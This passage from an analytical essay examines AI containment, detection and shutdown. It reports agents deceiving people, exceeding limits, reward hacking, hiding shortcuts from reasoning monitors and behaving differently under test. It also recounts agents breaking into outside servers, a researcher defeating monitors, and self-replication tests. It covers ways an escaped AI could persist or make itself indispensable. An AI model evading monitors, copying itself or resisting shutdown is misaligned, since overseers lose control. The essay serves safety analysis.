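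The need for access has affected how companies test dangerous models. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some specialists want to connect certain test environments to the internet under controlled conditions, because testers may miss some of what a model can do in a sealed environment. One of these specialists is Dan Lahav, whose company Irregular had accidentally given models internet access through faulty set-ups. The argument still has some force. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about how a system will behave in use should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, good behaviour in a sealed test is weak evidence about an agent that will have internet access. But a connected test can harm outsiders who did not agree to take part, so a realistic imitation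 of the internet seems a better first step.

### Containment for a limited time or a limited ability

Containment can be worth having even if it is neither perfect nor permanent, so a proof that no containment system could hold every possible AI would not make such systems useless. Manufacturers rate some safes, for example, by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and a 30-minute safe is good protection if a guard comes by every 20 minutes.

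Babcock and colleagues agree with critics of containment that it is "not a long-term solution", but defend its use while researchers are testing an AI and correcting its faults. They also think light containment would reduce the risk from less powerful systems, though it probably would not hold a superintelligence. A team that has not yet built a highly capable AI may only need containment that lasts until someone notices that the team has built one.

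Extra time helps only if people use it, which OpenAI largely failed to do in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Temporary containment also suits testing better than everyday use, because a developer can end a test by shutting down every copy, while a company may run an agent indefinitely and keep using the code it writes.

To contain an AI of limited ability, developers need a good estimate of that ability before they put the AI in the box. This is difficult if sealed tests don't show what models can do, or if a new model is suddenly much better than the last. How strong the box must be also depends on what is outside it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos could do too much damage for a general release, but expected to release similarly capable models more widely as defenders strengthened important systems and its own safeguards improved.

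An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch each escape route, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, supports stronger containment but also wants people to prepare for the possibility that even the best practices are not good enough. These are good reasons not to rely on containment alone, but much weaker reasons to abandon it, since a barrier that stops most escape attempts leaves fewer for people to detect and deal with.

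## Would an AI that evaded control be noticed?

Once an AI has got past a barrier, people can stop it only if they notice. Computer scientists have proved that nobody can build a perfect detector. These proofs are less discouraging than they sound, and a bigger problem in practice is that people miss real alarms among the many false ones.

### Why no detector can be perfect

The classic proof concerns computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued roughly as follows:

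1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always answers correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs.
3. Whichever answer the detector gives about this program is wrong.
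4. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

The program in step 2 is contrived, and the proof works even if nobody releases it. Because such a program can be written, every detector must fail on at least one program.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, argued that watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, would not solve the problem of detecting viruses, because viruses use the same computer services as legitimate programs. Under his definition, even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, is a virus when somebody uses it to build a new version of itself. He concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, which he considered unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Keeping everyday AI agents behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks, has the same drawback.

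Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this kind of reasoning to AI. They started from the halting problem. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A perfect harm detector, which could tell whether any program would harm people, would provide such a procedure. For any program and input, someone could build a larger program that first runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The larger program does harm only if the original stops, so the detector would reveal whether the original stops. Since no procedure can do this for every program, a perfect harm detector is impossible.

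To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with inputs as complex as the state of the world. Judging the machine would then require judging every program it might run. They also define containment as a procedure that blocks the machine whenever it would harm people and lets it act whenever it would not. Locking the machine in a vault forever doesn't meet this definition, because it blocks harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out a procedure that always judges correctly what to allow, but it doesn't limit how securely a machine can be confined.

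By similar reasoning, no general test could recognise every superintelligent program, so Alfonseca and colleagues warn that people may not know when one has arrived.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems cover all possible programs, but a defender only has to deal with particular ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers routinely predict what their own programs will do, and researchers have proved that particular programs work as intended. CSER also doubts that a superintelligence would need to be able to run arbitrary programs, since its designers could prevent this. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make the machine useless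 for the hardest problems, such as epidemics and poverty.

CSER seems to read the theorem correctly, but its hope that AI can be designed to behave predictably fits current AI poorly. Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from its weights what it will do. CSER itself accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

A defender can also tolerate some mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods could, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. Cohen suggested accepting false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that antivirus companies make this trade-off because customers dislike both false alarms and infections.

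If misses are much worse than false alarms, a defender can refuse every program that a checker cannot prove harmless. The company with the faulty billing program could accept only corrections written in a restricted style that an automatic checker can fully analyse. The checker might then guarantee that no accepted correction touches the payroll. But the company would also reject many good corrections, and the guarantee would cover only the harms that somebody had thought to specify.

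Another option is to monitor a program while it runs and block harmful actions, instead of judging the program in advance. Evans sees no theoretical reason why software could not do this perfectly. But it is hard to define "harmful" precisely enough to block every harmful action without also blocking useful ones. A museum guard can stop anyone carrying a painting out without predicting who will try, but the guard still needs to know which paintings may be removed.

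In an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observed that people use smartphones without proof that an app will not set off a catastrophe. They were unsure whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because people trust their phones after long experience with software that cannot make plans. But the theorem does not settle this doubt, which is about how a superintelligence would behave.

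### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000,000 agent runs are harmful. If its detector catches 99% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 1% of the alarms will be real, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of the runs correctly.

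Harmful runs have a low base rate, meaning that they are a tiny share of the total. People often neglect the base rate when they judge how likely an alarm is to be real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network that logged 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

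The low share of real alarms matters because people stop responding. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to research on people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Some of the detectors Axelsson reviewed raised false alarms 10 to 1,000 times too often for his hypothetical office, while the best came close to what it needed. The detectors date from the 1990s, so these results are a poor guide to current ones, but the arithmetic behind the office's requirement still applies. In one of the tests, detection rates also fell sharply for kinds of attack that were new to the detectors. An AI that used a new method to get past its controls could be harder to notice, though it may not need a new method to get past them.

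Harmful runs by AI agents may be far rarer than in the example. If the 10 harmful runs were among a billion runs instead of a million, the same detector would raise about a million false alarms.

A second check can help enormously. Suppose that the company adds another detector that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The results depend on whether the company raises an alarm when both detectors flag a run or when either does:

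| When the company raises an alarm | Harmful runs caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags the run | 9.9 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| Both detectors flag the run | 9.8 | about 1 | about 91% |
| Either detector flags the run | almost 10 | about 2,000 | about 0.5% |

If a person needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm, the alarms from one detector take about 340 hours. Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm reduces this to less than four hours and hardly increases the number of misses.

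This improvement depends on the detectors being independent, which is hard to achieve if, for example, both are copies of the same model. If the second detector also flagged half of the harmless runs the first wrongly flagged, about 500 false alarms would remain and only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

Investigators can also raise the base rate by narrowing their search. Suppose they find that agents have been misusing a shared service, and that 700 of the 2,000 runs that used it were harmful. The original detector would flag about 693 of the harmful runs and only one or two of the harmless ones. Misbehaviour by a large group of agents should therefore be much easier to recognise than misbehaviour by one, provided somebody connects the alarms.

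### How long human intruders go unnoticed

Security specialists call the time between an intrusion and its discovery dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise to intruders who established themselves in network-edge devices, which usually lack standard monitoring.

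The median combines very different kinds of intruder. Criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves, which shortens their dwell time. Spies have no reason to, and their median was 122 days, the same as for North Korean technology workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some intruders using one hidden program stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intrusion, they could no longer see how it had begun.

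These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true median for spies is probably longer. But companies may not hire Mandiant for minor intrusions that they catch and deal with quickly themselves, and their absence would make the overall median look longer than it is.

The North Korean workers are probably the closest human comparison to a misbehaving AI agent, because they have valid passwords, a real job and a reason to be on the network. The length of time they go undetected suggests that an AI trying to hide could go unnoticed for months if its developer watched it no more closely than companies watch their remote staff. An AI only trying to finish its task might reveal itself much sooner.

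Organisations often learn of an intrusion from outsiders. In 2025, they found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, up from 43% in 2024, and heard from an outside source in the rest. Likewise, an AI developer might not know that its system had escaped until a victim reported it.

### Is an AI easier to watch than a person?

An AI that evaded control would in some ways be much easier to notice than a human insider or intruder. A developer can record everything an agent reads, writes and does, and keep the record indefinitely. No employer has a comparable record of a human worker, and a company that has been broken into may have to work from whatever traces the intruder left.

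Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, on programming tasks. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching only actions and outputs. It is encouraging for people who hope to supervise systems more capable than themselves that the weaker model could do this. However, both models are now well behind the leading ones, and o3-mini may have had little reason or ability to hide what it was thinking.

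A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only if it reflects what the model is doing. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised openly stated shortcuts, in which the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers therefore have to choose between using the reasoning as evidence and training the model to make it look better.

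A highly capable AI also needs a lot of computing power, while a human intruder can work from a laptop. Somebody has to supply the AI's chips and pay for its electricity. Unexplained computing use could be a strong clue at an ordinary company but would be a weaker one at an AI developer, where huge numbers of legitimate agents are already running.

Defenders also have AI, and it helped Hugging Face detect and investigate the July attack. AI monitors can read far more than people can and don't get tired, though a monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may make the same mistakes.

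Other differences make an AI harder to watch. One is that it can do a great deal before a person has read the first alert. Some human criminals now move that fast too. Often one group breaks in and another takes over to steal data or demand a ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time between these steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

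The full records are also too long for people to read. A company that runs millions of agents has to use software to select which records a person will see, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

People also routinely trust agents. Security software often looks for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant suddenly running programs on a server. A coding agent runs programs on servers all day, and its owners want it to find unexpected solutions, so it is hard to say what would be unusual for it.

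Finally, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A company that tests its monitors on staged misbehaviour may get a misleading result if the model acts differently when it detects a test. Burglar alarms don't have this problem, because a door opens the same way in a drill as in a burglary.

A developer that records everything and uses several good monitors should be able to notice a misbehaving agent sooner than most companies notice a spy. But if the AI were running on somebody else's machines, the developer could no longer record its actions or read its reasoning. Defenders would have to look for the kinds of traces that human intruders leave, along with signs of heavy computing use.

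### Recording, understanding and acting

"Noticing" an AI that has evaded control can mean that a computer recorded a signal, that somebody understood it, or that somebody acted on it. A developer can succeed at one step and fail at the next. In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw that agents were exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant, and in a later case the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown failed.

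Recording is the easiest to improve, since it mostly requires storage and a decision about what to keep. Records are useful even if nobody reads them right away, because investigators can later search them for things they did not know to look for at the time. But reading a record two months later does nothing to stop the agent in the meantime.

Understanding an alert is harder, because a serious problem often looks minor at first. Kutscher advises companies to treat routine alerts about malicious software as urgent, because a much more damaging intrusion may follow within seconds. This is good advice for any single alert, but following it for every alert would soon exhaust a company's staff. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that responding to every signal is costly because so many are false, but a company that ignores them gets no benefit from having a detector.

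The dilemma may be less severe for AI agents than for people, because interrupting an agent does much less harm. A company that locks out an employee by mistake loses a day's work and some goodwill, and one that disconnects its network may have to stop trading, but an agent can usually wait. If the company in the earlier example automatically paused every run that its first detector flagged, it would interrupt about 1,010 runs out of a million, or 0.1%. The second detector could then release nearly all the harmless ones within minutes and leave about 11 runs for people to examine.

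Pausing an agent first and investigating afterwards would also solve much of the problem of speed, since nobody would have to understand an alarm before the agent stopped. It would be less suitable for agents that run something urgent, such as a hospital's systems, where an interruption could do harm. It would not stop harmful runs that the first detector missed, and it works only if the developer can still pause the agent.

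## Could an escaped AI keep running, and could it be stopped?

A developer can pause an agent that runs on the developer's servers, but not a copy whose weights have reached someone else's machines. Such a copy would have to keep itself running, however, and a large model needs much more to keep running than a worm does.

### An AI compared with a worm

| | Worm or botnet program | Leading AI model | Small AI model |
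|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tiny | Hundreds of gigabytes or more | A few gigabytes upwards |
| Hardware | Almost any computer with the right flaw | Many specialised chips | One specialised chip, or sometimes a cheap household device |
| Running cost | Almost nothing | High | Low |
| Ability to adapt | None, unless its owners send new instructions | High | Moderate, but improving |
| Dependence on others' services | Low for a worm; a botnet needs a way to receive instructions | High: data centres, and money or stolen access to use them | Low |

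The size of a large model helps defenders. The Slammer worm fitted into one 404-byte network message. A model that researchers used in a 2026 test of self-copying took up about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. That is roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. A file that large takes about 16 minutes to send over a gigabit-per-second connection, whereas the number of machines infected with Slammer doubled within seconds. Experts told Live Science that such large transfers would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network. They would stand out less in a data centre where people routinely move models.

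Hardware and running costs also help defenders. A worm can go unnoticed on an old office computer because it uses so little of the machine. A leading model needs many expensive chips, mostly in data centres whose owners track who uses them. The owner would probably notice if an AI hijacked these chips, and an AI that rented them would need an income and usually some proof of identity. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the resources required made it "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Mythos to replicate itself. This seems right for an AI spreading between ordinary computers, but it is less certain for one moving between data centres that already run such models.

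Dependence on other people's services can help either an escaped AI or the people trying to stop it. If the AI rents its machines, the cloud provider can close its account. Defenders cut Conficker off from its owners because it had to look up its instructions, but an AI with its own weights would not need instructions from anyone. It could also stay in one place and control other machines remotely, as OpenAI's agents did when they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Shutting down the model would then end the planning, but any programs it had left running would continue.

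Defenders' clearest disadvantage is that an AI could adapt. Past worms followed fixed instructions, so a patch for the flaws they used stopped them on every machine that had it, but an AI could look for another flaw. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype that learns as it spreads, which its makers think could help the world prepare for such threats. Such malware could make decisions that human hackers have traditionally made, though not all experts are alarmed (Page, 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*). Patching would still close the easiest routes and force such a program to do more work, which would give defenders more chances to notice it.

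### Tests of self-copying

The British government's AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025, is a set of 20 evaluations of the abilities that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. It divides them into four groups:

- Obtaining weights: whether the AI can get its own weights out of a controlled environment.
- Replicating onto new computers: whether it can set up a working copy of itself elsewhere.
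- Obtaining resources: whether it can acquire the money or computing power to run more copies.
- Persistence: whether it can keep its access and avoid coming back under human control for long periods.

The Institute tested seven leading models in sandboxes, simulating outside services where possible. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This standard is fairly lenient, because a model that succeeded only 7% of the time would meet it if the attempts were independent. An AI trying to stay hidden might not get ten attempts, since a failure could alert somebody.

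The models were good at tasks with clear procedures, such as renting suitable machines from a provider's website. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They struggled to get model weights past realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running. They all failed a test that required faking an identity check, but the Institute expected later models to do much better on it because image generators had already improved.

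The scores may understate what the models could do. Some models refused to continue once they noticed that they were in a simulation, and others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical. Passing every evaluation would not prove that a model could replicate itself, because the Institute tested each ability separately. But a model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate. The results are also more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

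Palisade Research tested the whole process in May 2026. It told AI agents to replicate, gave them software tools and pointed them at a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers. An attempt counted as a success if the agent broke into a computer and left a working AI there that could continue the attack. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 6–19% of attempts. A smaller Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each succeeded in 33%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%.

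The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead of themselves, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Their scores therefore leave out one of the hardest steps, stealing a closely guarded model's weights from its developer. The copies were also less capable than the agents that made them, so Claude's 81% success rate on the first computer doesn't imply the same rate on the next, where a Qwen model would be doing the work.

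Outside experts objected that the test was much easier than attacking a real network. One expert, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that Palisade had planted the flaws for the agents to find, and said he knew of nobody who had seen a language model spread this way outside a laboratory. Watkins called the steps "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the result as a worm "with a planner attached". Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world, but the planted flaws make that assumption very uncertain.

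The objection is a good reason to distrust the percentages as forecasts, but it casts less doubt on the trend. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in about 5% of attempts at the same kind of task, so the models had become far better at it within a year. Two months after the study, OpenAI's agents broke into real systems that had no planted flaws, though they did not take their weights with them. The remaining doubt is mostly whether an AI could move its weights to a real network and keep a copy running there while people looked for it.

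Palisade's experiment also tested only whether the agents could replicate, and they did so because somebody told them to. According to a 2025 study that Live Science mentions, an AI's objectives, autonomy and access to tools matter far more than whether it can copy itself. For now, Watkins is more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

### Smaller and cheaper models

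Much of the defenders' advantage depends on the AI being large. Models capable enough to outwit most defenders are currently hard to move and expensive to run, while smaller models are less capable. This advantage shrinks as small models improve. In Palisade's test, the smaller Qwen model, running on a single data-centre chip, did better than the larger one from an earlier generation. The AI worm described in *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* (Harper, 2026) also used an open model on one such chip.

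Most household devices don't have even one specialised chip, but some models no longer need one. Anthropic's security testers found that cheap television boxes could run capable AI models. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the testers think worms built on small models may soon be able to spread across poorly secured devices of this kind. Such devices are hard to defend because their owners rarely monitor them and many never receive updates. There would also be no large cloud bill to reveal the worm, although an owner might notice that the television had become slow.

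This is a warning about what may happen soon, not a report of a worm already at large. A small model on a television box would be much less capable than the systems that broke into Hugging Face. It might cause the same kind of trouble as an ordinary botnet, but be better at finding new ways in. That would be a serious security problem, but not a permanent loss of control. The most worrying case is a small model as capable as the leading models of 2026. Models are steadily getting smaller and cheaper, so it would be unwise to assume that this will take long.

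### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI does not need to move its weights if it can run in secret on its developer's own computers. These have the right hardware, and large AI workloads are normal there. METR studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and provided non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evidence falls under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation:

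- Means: the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially where it was easy to check progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.
- Motive: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.
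- Opportunity: monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool it.

METR tested the last point from inside Anthropic. One of its researchers spent weeks playing a misbehaving AI and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered notes and brainstorming. METR found that the most capable models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so it judged that they would find the monitors very hard to defeat. That protection would disappear if future models could plan without writing anything down.

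METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The Hugging Face incident that summer fits this judgement quite well, since OpenAI stopped its agents soon after it understood what they were doing.

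METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", so the reassuring half of its conclusion should not be applied to the models of December 2026 without new evidence. METR also acknowledged limits in its process. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. These choices are more likely to have made the companies look better than worse. But METR wrote the conclusions itself, and the public report did not need the companies' approval.

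METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on several companies appears to have come out by early December. The terms of its single-company reviews have varied considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That review concerned AI that speeds up AI research, so it does not update METR's estimate of how well a rogue deployment could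 survive.

Independent evaluators' access is improving. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A one-month study could easily miss an agent that misbehaved the next month.

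Better access does not guarantee a reliable conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it themselves rather than just trust the investigators' conclusions.

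### When switching it off works

Switching the AI off is a good solution when one organisation owns every machine it runs on and knows where they all are, because even a very capable AI needs hardware with power. The company with the faulty billing program, for example, can end its agent's session or turn off the computer. OpenAI had these advantages in July 2026 but still overlooked one version of its model at first. A single owner therefore needs an accurate list of what is running as well as a way to switch it off.

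An AI is much harder to shut down if defenders don't know where all its copies are. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies on other people's machines and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. They would miss ten on average. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding every copy would be about 0.004%. The remaining copies might be harmless if they lacked the resources to spread again, and defenders could keep looking for them. But they would be more dangerous than the leftover Conficker infections, which did little without instructions from the worm's operators, because each copy could make new plans. If the copies ran an open-weight model, nobody could withdraw that model from use, because anyone could already have downloaded it.

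Switching off an AI can also be too disruptive, even if it is easy to do. Suppose the billing company gradually gives its agent all the billing, payroll and customer complaints, and the employees who used to do this work leave. The owner can still stop the agent at any time, but doing so would stop the company. The owner may wait for better evidence that something is wrong, which gives the agent more time. The operators of a hospital or an electricity grid would face a harder choice. The company could stay able to run without the agent by retaining some people who know the work and having them practise regularly. This would cost money every year for an emergency that might never happen, so a business facing competition might well neglect it.

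Developers, cloud providers and governments might each be able to shut down some of the machines running an escaped AI without anyone having the authority to shut down all of them. A developer can stop its own servers, but it has no right to enter a customer's building or order a foreign cloud provider to delete a copy. The provider may want proof before it interrupts a paying customer, and a government may have the power to act only inside its own borders. WannaCry was an exception, because one outsider could use its kill switch without anyone's permission.

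An AI that wanted to survive could try to create these conditions by spreading to machines its operators don't know about or making itself indispensable. People could also create them without the AI's help. Companies already run the same model across many data centres for convenience, and customers build their work around it because it is useful.

### Three extreme responses

If an AI did spread around the world, governments might consider measures that would otherwise be absurd. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes the AI poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity or to the continuity of the American government. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would be better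 whenever people could identify specific targets.

The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space, which could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer calculates that it might take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Even then it might not work, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce it about tenfold, and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded targets. Long power lines are more exposed, so the attack could cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also cut off power to hospitals and to the people fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

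A global internet shutdown could keep the AI's copies from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that directs traffic between networks, interfering with the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the network. The internet's designers made it redundant, which is a great advantage in ordinary failures but a problem here:

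- Directing traffic: the United States would need simultaneous control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably based abroad. A very capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
- Names: this is more feasible, because American organisations run nine of the 12 top-level services and organisations in allied countries run the others. But many computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses without needing names at all.
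- Physical connections: there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private networks. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection on any useful timescale would be impossible.

Any effective shutdown would badly disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and much else. It would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this work without the internet. The Morris worm caused this problem on a small scale.

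The third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, and they would do less direct damage. But nobody has built them, and they might become a second problem. A hunter that needed permission for every step could be too slow, while one with enough freedom to compete might escape control itself. A built-in kill switch would reduce that risk, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to shut the hunter down. The hunter would have one important advantage, because people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find.

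Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He considers trying specialised AI first, then restrictions on the internet, and the pulse as a last resort, but thinks even this combination might not be enough. His analysis is preliminary and gives no probabilities. It also assumes the AI is extremely capable and already almost everywhere, so it does not show that people would fail to stop a weaker AI or one they caught earlier. It is much better evidence against waiting for a clear catastrophe and expecting one government to have an emergency fix.

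### Preparing for an emergency

Vermeer recommends agreeing on a response before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice has poor options. With preparation, many companies and governments could each deal with the machines under their control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials and advised the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

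Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks did not yet share a common way to escalate a problem. They recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting of incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach is a strong reason to set a reporting deadline.

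Somani and colleagues also want quick, flexible containment measures, better protection for model weights, and more information sharing across borders. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. They think ordinary security tools remain essential but may not be enough.

They also recommend tracking computing resources. A leading model needs a great deal of hardware, so tracking could help authorities find one running without permission. It would be little use for finding a small model on somebody's television box.

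## What follows from treating an AI as an adversary

Most engineers try to protect what they build against accidental threats such as worn parts, storms and careless users. Computer security specialists also have to protect it against people who want it to fail. An AI that looks for ways around its limits is more like such a person than like a storm, so AI developers can borrow many methods from computer security, though people disagree about how much those methods will help.

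### Bad luck and adversaries

Suppose the company's billing program has a flaw that only one input in a billion triggers. If customers enter 1,000 random inputs a day, they will trigger it about once every 2,700 years, and few engineers would delay a product to fix it. But an adversary who finds that input can enter it every day. Years of trouble-free use are therefore poor evidence that a system can survive an attack, though they are good evidence that it can survive bad luck.

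*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) illustrates this difference with two imaginary computers. Most programmers work on Murphy's computer, where whatever can go wrong eventually will, while security specialists work on Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about the exchanges of messages that computers use to prove who they are. These often contain only two to five messages, yet a serious flaw in one published design went unnoticed for 12 years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to write, went unnoticed for 17.

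Attackers rarely tried to break the encryption. Surveys of banks and electricity meters found that most real failures came from mistakes in design and management. The makers of one prepaid meter protected the amount of credit on a customer's token but forgot to protect the price per unit, so a forged token could keep a meter running almost forever.

The security writer Bruce Schneier calls the habit of looking for such gaps the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he recalls opening a toy ant farm that contained a card to send off for live ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address written on the card. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* uses the same story to explain why security specialists take odd behaviour seriously even when it seems harmless.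 In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents left a note asking other agents for a missing file, which was also odd but seemingly harmless.

Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as floods and lightning, but added that these are often far more likely than sabotage. That is a useful warning for AI developers too. Anthropic's models reached three real organisations because someone had set up a test wrongly, and a developer who worried only about scheming AI could easily have missed the mistake.

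### Principles that carry over

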